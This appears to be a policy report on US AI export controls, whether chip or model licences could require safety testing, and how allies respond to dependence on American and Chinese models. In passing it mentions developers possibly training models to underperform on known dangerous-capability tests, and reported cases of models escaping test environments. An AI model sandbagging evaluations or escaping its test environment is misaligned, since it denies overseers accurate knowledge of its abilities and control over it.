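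### Whether any export tool requires a test

No published US export rule, quota, export package or trade deal requires an AI model to pass a safety test. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights depended on computation, not test results. The technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea do not make supply conditional on joint testing work. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the program's criteria as compliance with its rules, its policy goals, national security and cybersecurity.

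Some terms remain secret, including the security requirements in the Gulf chip licences, so an undisclosed testing clause could exist. The closest known case is Anthropic's promise to give Commerce early access to some future models, but Commerce published no score that the company had to reach and did not apply the arrangement to any other developer.

### How a test could become a licence condition

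BIS already makes some exports depend on laboratory results, such as the performance checks on H200 chips for China. It could use the same procedure for models, but most buyers in close allies such as Germany and Japan need no licence for advanced chips, so BIS has no licence to which it could attach a testing condition. It would first have to require one and then waive it for buyers that accepted testing, much as it exempts countries that copy its controls on chip-making machines.

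Suppose a French developer wants 20,000 advanced chips to train a frontier model. The arrangement could work like this:

1. BIS requires a licence for very large chip orders by anyone training a model above a published threshold, and creates an exception for developers that agree to testing.
2. The developer signs a certificate naming a recognised tester, which could be CAISI or a French or British institute.
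3. Before release, it gives the tester two versions of the model. One has its safeguards off, to show what the model can do, and the other is the version customers will use, to show whether the safeguards hold.
4. The tester tells BIS only whether the developer completed the tests and fixed any serious problems. The details stay confidential.
5. If the developer releases the model without doing so, it loses the exception for future chips.

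Both versions are needed because a test of ability alone would give perverse results. If BIS restricted any model able to complete The Last Ones in more than half its attempts, the rule would cover the best closed American models, which succeeded six and seven times in ten, even if their normal safeguards blocked the attack. It would not cover Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not block it.

Small samples would also let dangerous models through by luck. A model with a true success rate of 60% would still have about a 37% chance of passing a ten-attempt test by succeeding no more than five times. If the developer could retake the test once, the chance of passing at least once would rise to 60%. With 100 attempts per test, the chance of a lucky pass falls below 3%. Running more attempts need not be very expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt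 on a similar simulated network cost about £65.

### What testers could object to

The British and American institutes rely on developers to give them models voluntarily. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, who directs the British institute, told a parliamentary committee in September that its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of the most capable models. If a poor result could stop a company from exporting, the company would have reason to share as little as possible, as late as possible. It might stop providing versions without safeguards, which are the most informative to test, or train its models to do badly on known tests of dangerous abilities.

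This is a serious objection to a pass mark, but access is already less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order on Anthropic turned the framework into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. An article in War on the Rocks takes a similar view and calls for a formal licensing body. Developers may have more to fear from testers under secret criteria and sudden orders than under a published rule. OpenAI has asked for compulsory testing by CAISI before release, although The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

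A license condition that required developers to take the test and fix the problems it found would be easier for testers to work with than one that required a certain score. Developers would be penalized for refusing to address a weakness but not for revealing it. The testers would still need enough staff to meet licensing deadlines. CAISI would also need protection from political interference, because it is poorly placed to rule on a company's competitors if its director can be removed within days for having worked at that company.

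### What allies could object to

An allied government might support testing in principle but reject a test it cannot inspect. The cyber test in the June 2026 order is classified, so a French developer could lose access to chips after failing a test that no French official had seen. American officials could reasonably reply that publishing the questions would help developers train for them and might help attackers. Canada's safety institute has suggested a compromise for evaluations in general, in which testers publish each test's purpose and method and withhold only dangerous data and working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

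Allies would also object to a testing agency with a commercial stake. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and its mandate includes securing US dominance of international standards. A European developer that failed its test would suspect protectionism, even if the testers had been careful and fair.

The White House's request in September that developers withhold new models from the British institute will have made this harder. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the October reversal as a big win for Britain. But the request, though short-lived, showed that Washington could decide whether an ally's testers saw a model at all.

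Allied institutes could run the tests, and BIS could accept their results. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that two governments can test a model together and publish a shared finding within a week. Governments would still have to agree on what result is acceptable and on how hard to push a model before scoring it, a point on which the three institutes differed in 2024. Recognizing the institutes' results would also divide partners again, because Taiwan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are very important to the trade in AI chips but don't belong to the network.

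## How allied governments have responded to dependence

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski take these figures from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which tracks national AI programmes. Allies therefore knew they relied on foreign suppliers. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed them how quickly they could lose one.

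Stargardter reports that five days after the order, at the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron warned Washington that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be cut off at any moment. According to Newsday (2026), he called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. The warning suited a government that wants French developers to win customers, but later evidence can test its prediction about buyers.

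### Governments that complied

Some governments kept their supply by doing what Washington asked. The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls on chip-making machines, Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, and Malaysia told its data centres to follow the November rule on rented computing. The United Arab Emirates went furthest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

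All of these governments accepted security standards, so their compliance says little about whether they would accept a law requiring model tests.

The Emirates has built up its own AI industry while complying with US requirements. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has released its own Falcon family of open-weight models.

### Bargaining for access

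In early July 2026, an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue, including how often officials would meet and at what level. The talks were expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

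The Commission's immediate aim was to get Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing the model with selected organisations. Anthropic had planned to extend the scheme to 150 more. In the meantime the Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. By October the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. However, Commerce had kept the power to withdraw Anthropic's models again.

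The United Arab Emirates asked for a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should take part so that everyone was "applying similar standards in controlling such technologies" and no one had standards imposed on them. He was talking about security, specifically who may obtain the technology. The same argument would apply to safety tests, since a government is more likely to enforce a standard that it helped to write.

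Woodward and Rogoyski advise allies to seek the kind of assurances governments negotiate for energy supplies: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. An ally could offer to test models or report incidents in return. Public accounts of the EU and Emirati requests mention no such offer.

Allies do have things that American developers need. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points to the shortage of computing power, which led Anthropic to agree in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a rival's data centre. If Europe hosted more of that capacity, cutting off European users would hurt American companies more. But Commerce issued the June order even though it badly hurt an American company.

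### National computing and national models

Governments have announced large sums for "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability under national control. The table separates their plans from what they had built, spent or put into use by mid-2026. Woodward and Rogoyski collected most of the figures.

| Government | Planned | Built, spent or in use | Main remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030; a £750 million supercomputer; a national open-weight model due in late 2026 | Public capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year | American frontier models and chips |
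| European Union | €200 billion of investment; four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Gigafactories still at the planning stage | Imported chips; expensive electricity |
| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt campus | About $148 billion reportedly deployed; Falcon models released | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion; 2,200 megawatts of data centres | Arabic-language models | American technology and its conditions |
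| India | A supercomputer financed by the Emirates | Sarvam models, trained on Indian languages, used in health and education | Foreign capital and chips |

An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. Most of Britain's 21 exaFLOPS come from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If the EU built five gigafactories, they would hold about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 already in Colossus 2, a single xAI data centre.

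AI Frontiers reports that the EU has scaled down its gigafactory plans and repeatedly delayed a law meant to speed up data-centre construction. It also notes that Meta plans $125 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has suggested that Europe should not try to win the race at the frontier.

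About 70% of the national projects in the CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that moves its work from an American cloud company to a national data centre full of Nvidia chips is less exposed to that company's decisions, but it still needs Washington's permission, or at least its tolerance, to replace the chips.

European models have struggled to find users. The German digital industry association Bitkom surveyed 603 companies and found that none of those using AI used Mistral, according to etailment's *Deepseek* (2026). A survey of that size could miss a small customer base but not a popular product. Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha have merged to pool their resources, but they still spend far less than the leading American developers.

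### What an ally can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country starting with little capability cannot realistically train frontier models. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion before anyone has paid the researchers. They think four narrower goals are feasible:

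- **Running models at home:** data centres under national control that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and critical services, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- **Control of data:** legal power to audit AI systems and decide who sees the data passing through them, at modest cost.
- **National models:** open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs, for a few million dollars each.
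- **Testing and skills:** staff who can evaluate and operate models, for tens of millions of dollars a year.

A country can also train a model that matches an older one, because better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. If the leading developer spends $500 million on a training run today, an ally could match that model in two years, after three halvings, for roughly $62 million, ignoring cheaper hardware. But the ally's model would be two years behind. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model is good enough for sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but not for matching attackers who have a newer one.

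Funding for testing matters most for safety standards, because a government that can evaluate models can set a rule without relying on CAISI and apply it to Chinese models as well as American ones. The European Commission's research centre and ENISA are to build a joint platform for testing AI safety, in response to recent cases of models escaping their test environments. AI Frontiers proposes that France, Germany and the Netherlands also coordinate their evaluations and incident monitoring with Britain, India, South Korea, Japan and Canada. This would let allies share safety standards without American pressure.

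### How long Galileo took

Satellite navigation is the best-known case of allies building a substitute for a service that Washington controlled. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, which could throw off a receiver's position by about 100 metres. It then stopped but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. EU ministers approved developing Galileo in 2002 despite American objections. Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars.

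Some argue that the possibility of losing access to GPS was enough to make Europe build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because no assurance is fully credible. The history supports this argument, since Europe kept building Galileo even after the United States announced in 2007 that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Assurances about AI may be even harder to believe, because the suppliers are private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

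Galileo also shows how long this kind of leverage can last. It began offering services in December 2016, more than 14 years after ministers approved it, and Europeans relied on GPS in the meantime. They still use GPS, because modern phones combine signals from several systems. But Europe gained protection from a cut-off and some influence over standards. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, which Washington had much less reason to do before Europe committed to building its own system.

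Catching up is harder in AI than in navigation. Europe could catch up in navigation because a navigation system does much the same job for decades. An ally that spent 14 years matching the AI models of 2026 would finish with obsolete ones.

### Whether US controls push allies towards Chinese models

Allies could download a substitute instead of building one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order sent European and Asian customers looking for "less erratic sources", and that Chinese open-weight models are the obvious choice. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction about countries deciding which technology to adopt.

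Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland und Europa* describes a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send work to competing models. In July and August 2026, Chinese models processed 58% of the text that EU users sent through it, and 61% in Germany. A year earlier, their EU share was about 15%.

But American companies made the same change. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of their use at roughly 60% in July and cites an estimate of less than 10% a year before. Americans also lost Fable 5 in June, but they had much less reason than Europeans to fear a ban on foreigners. If that fear were the main cause, the European share should have risen faster than the American one, but it did not. Both groups were probably responding to price and quality.

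According to etailment, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $50 from Fable 5, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4. These price differences make market shares measured in tokens misleading. If every Chinese token cost as little as DeepSeek's and every other token as much as Fable's, the Chinese models' 58% of tokens would account for about 2% of spending.

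Bitkom's survey, which counts companies, produced very different results. Among German companies that use AI, 76% use OpenAI, up from 70% a year earlier, while 2% use DeepSeek and 1% use Alibaba's Qwen. The companies' main concerns about Chinese models were data protection and cybersecurity. Both sets of figures can be right, because one start-up running automated software may process more text than thousands of office workers using ChatGPT. Together they suggest that Chinese models are spreading quickly among developers but hardly at all as everyday office tools.

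One company, the German search engine Ecosia, replaced OpenAI's models with Mistral's in May, before the June order, then dropped Mistral in October for open models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Its chief executive said Mistral was a year behind its competitors and also mentioned Mistral's dependence on foreign investors. The change cut Ecosia's costs by about half. Concern about dependence played some part in the decision to drop the French company.

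Governments have been more cautious. The European Commission's research centre and ENISA have been testing Chinese open-weight models, and the Commission says it has no current plans to use them in its own work.

### The performance gap and the cost of switching

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by etailment. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models in the British and American test. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Washington therefore has much more leverage over a hospital network that wants Mythos to find its security weaknesses than over a company that wants help writing reports.

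Switching between hosted models can be quick, as Ecosia's two changes in about five months show. But according to the study of OpenRouter, companies that build their products around one model face high switching costs. A bank or ministry would also have to repeat its security and legal checks.

A government that wants a fallback nobody else can switch off needs the hardware to run the model itself. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s, leaving none for running the model. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about $1.6 million at H100 prices, excluding servers, power and staff. Most allies can afford that, but the chips will usually be American, so a Chinese model would let an ally avoid Washington's control of models but not its control of chips.

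### China's own draft controls

Relying on Chinese models also means relying on Beijing. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any of three tests: training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain abilities. The AI Diffusion Rule also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

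| How an ally uses a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Runs weights that are already public | Exempt |
| Uses the model over the internet | Outside the controls |
| Runs an unpublished model above a threshold on its own servers | The developer needs a licence |
| Uses such a model on servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Automatic licence possible |
| Downloads a large new model that the developer wants to publish | Simplified procedure promised, details unsettled |

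ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations, but that four, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. Developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final, because anything already public stays exempt. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the threshold would soon cover many more models.

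The draft isn't final. The comment period closed on 15 November, and on 1 December Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the scope as undecided. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

Some Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made new models less capable of cyberattacks. These changes came around the time of China's draft ban on exporting some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, but the draft may be only part of the reason. Beijing had also been signalling concern about AI risks in other ways, and American developers were restricting their most dangerous models.

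If the draft did contribute, it is a rare case of export policy changing how developers build a model, as the June order did in the United States. Allies would benefit from safer Chinese models without having taken part in the decision, but they would also have fewer new weights to download.

Washington could also restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July, after reports that US officials were considering limits on them, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights on their own servers, because either Washington or Beijing could close the websites and cloud services that distribute them.

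### How long American leverage may last

Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that the June order has cost Washington much of its power over allies. OpenAI's share of German business users was still growing in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and Chatham House expects users to find a way around any single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls may eventually fail, but answer that they fail slowly and that a country locked out for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime.

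Washington's leverage also depends on what it threatens to withhold. Allies already have cheap substitutes for ordinary office work, and AI Frontiers judged in June that losing Fable 5 did Europe little immediate harm. Attaching a costly safety rule to such a model would probably send customers elsewhere. Washington has more leverage with models that find software flaws, but only while they stay well ahead of open models.

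Chips are the slowest to replace. Even if Huawei could make enough of them, an ally would have to rewrite software built for Nvidia chips and accept a Chinese supplier that Washington is trying to exclude. A European company can switch from GPT to Qwen without buying new processors, so a safety condition attached to its chips would still apply after the switch, but one attached to GPT would not.
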